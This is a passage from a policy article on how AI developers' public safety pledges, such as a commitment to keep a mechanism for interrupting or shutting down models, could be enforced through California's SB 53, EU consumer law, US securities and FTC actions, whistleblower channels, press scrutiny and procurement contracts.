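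A signatory could give the pledges the same backing by copying them into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. California could then penalise the company for breaking them. In May, after the dispute, OpenAI instead separated its legal framework from the Preparedness Framework. This makes a similar complaint harder to bring, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change.

### Consumer and securities law

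A company that makes a false public promise can also break laws that are not specific to AI. Under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the company has told them it is bound by the code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy.

The interruption pledge is fairly firm, and an inspector could verify whether a mechanism exists. Most clauses in which developers only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something would fail the test. A court might not treat the Call as a code of conduct. It might also be hard to show that someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would have chosen another one had they known it lacked a shutdown mechanism. Any page on which a signatory advertises its signature to customers is still worth saving, because a case would probably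 depend on it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, but this can take years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled. A $5 billion penalty came only in 2019, after the commission accused the company of violating the settlement.

Investors may be quicker to act, since they can sue over a false statement that mattered to the value of their shares. Microsoft is already listed, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August. But American courts often treat general ethical promises as aspirations. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's code of ethics while the company was publicly promoting it.

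A precise claim carries more legal risk than a vague one. If OpenAI told investors that it could stop any research job within 35 seconds, knowing that it couldn't, the investors would have a much stronger case against it than if it had only signed the Call. Unfortunately, this gives company lawyers a reason to recommend vague language. A signatory that publishes measured stopping times deserves some credit for accepting a risk that a competitor that publishes nothing avoids.

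### Whistleblowers, customers and the press

All of these routes need evidence, and often only employees have it. In the Call, policy makers promise that whistleblowers will be able to raise concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". The promise covers systemic risks, so it might not help someone who reports a minor breach. The companies recognise the importance of protecting their researchers but do not promise to do so.

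SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the Act, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Neither covers a breach of the Paris Call by itself. An engineer who knows that a shutdown drill failed would be wise to get legal advice before reporting it, and to explain in the report what danger the failure creates or which law it breaks.

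Journalists and watchdogs can act without waiting for a regulator. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, and Anthropic responded that it still stood by them. Publicity works best when the breach is easy to explain, such as a missing safety report. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was harder to explain because it was partly about the meaning of one phrase in a long policy.

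Customers have a stronger tool, because they can make the pledges legally binding by writing them into contracts. A hospital or ministry could require its supplier to keep both pledges, report known risks within a fixed time, and prove once a year that it can stop its models. If the supplier failed, the customer could end the contract or claim damages. Small customers have little bargaining power against OpenAI or Microsoft, but governments buy a lot of software. Governments that signed the Call could put these terms in their next contracts without waiting for new legislation or the G20.
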